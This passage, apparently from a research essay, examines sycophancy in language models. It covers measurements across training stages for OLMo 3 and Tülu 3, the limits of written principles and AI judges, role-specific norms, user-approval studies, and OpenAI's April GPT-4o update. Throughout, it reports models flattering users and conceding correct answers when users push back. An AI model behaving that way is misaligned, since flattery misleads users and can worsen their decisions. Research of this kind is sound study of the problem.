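They don't remove sycophancy that a model has already learned. Yang and colleagues measured it after each stage of training, using one test in which a user disputes a correct answer, one in which the user states an opinion and one in which the user asks for advice:

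| Model and test | After example answers | After preferences | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, disputed answers | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| OLMo 3, opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| OLMo 3, advice | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3, disputed answers | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Tülu 3, opinions | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, advice | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across all three families, preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In five of the six comparisons above, sycophancy was higher after the checkable-reward stage than before, though often only slightly. These models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and their developers may have optimised less strongly for preferences than OpenAI did. Human approval could also have influenced the models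 earlier, if the example answers came from chatbots that had themselves been trained on preferences.

**Written principles** can correct judgement errors that their writers foresee. A rule against flattery applies even when users enjoy being flattered. But the rule has to be turned into a reward, usually by having a language model judge the answers, and that judge can misapply it, so fit error remains, now measured against the rule. AI judges also have biases. In a dataset where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all compared the same answers, Findeis and colleagues found that the preference for longer answers was weakest among the experts (0.30–0.32) and strongest in GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). A principle also does nothing if nobody tests whether the model follows it. The Model Spec, for example, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the April update.

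When a user's preferences are unsettled, developers can use a written principle to decide how the system should behave, but this doesn't show what the user wants. That may be reasonable for choices such as how blunt to be by default, as long as users can change the setting.

**Role-specific norms** would go further and replace preferences as the goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values can't be traded off on a single scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise a single score. They would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. A pharmacist, for example, should tell a customer that antibiotics don't cure colds, even if the customer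 would prefer a different answer.

This proposal deals best with unsettled preferences, because an assistant can follow a norm such as "offer both versions and ask" without knowing which poem the user likes. It doesn't remove fit error, since the system still has to learn what its role requires in cases nobody wrote down. Judgement error can also return if the people who negotiate the standards are mistaken. Pharmacists have long-established professional standards, but people have barely begun to agree on what a companion chatbot owes its users. Preferences would still matter in many roles, because part of an assistant's job is to give people what they ask for.

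### The case for keeping approval

User approval provides information that the alternatives lack. Only the user knows whether an explanation was clear to them, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Arena voters favour correct answers as well as long ones. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised two days after the release that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

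People don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. When the researchers prompted it to be more sycophantic, the gap grew to 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

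By contrast, the participants in Cheng's experiments on personal conflicts preferred the sycophantic replies. Cheng compared these with replies that challenged the user, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with extreme sycophancy. Approval may therefore peak at a moderate level of flattery, close to what current models already provide. If so, training on approval would hold models at that level rather than make them ever more flattering, but that level may still be more than is good for users.

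Advice at that level can still help. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot did 0.12 standard deviations better on tasks with a correct answer than those who had no chatbot. Their choices also moved away from their initial leanings on average, and only a small minority of the 249 experts surveyed had expected a shift that large.

For the April update, OpenAI trained on thumbs ratings and then relied on an A/B test whose measures included thumbs ratings. Any error in what users approved could therefore pass both stages. A developer could instead keep one kind of approval out of training and use it only as a check, for instance by asking people a month later whether the model's advice had worked out. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would use better-informed judgements, but if the company also trains on them, it will need another measure to find their errors.
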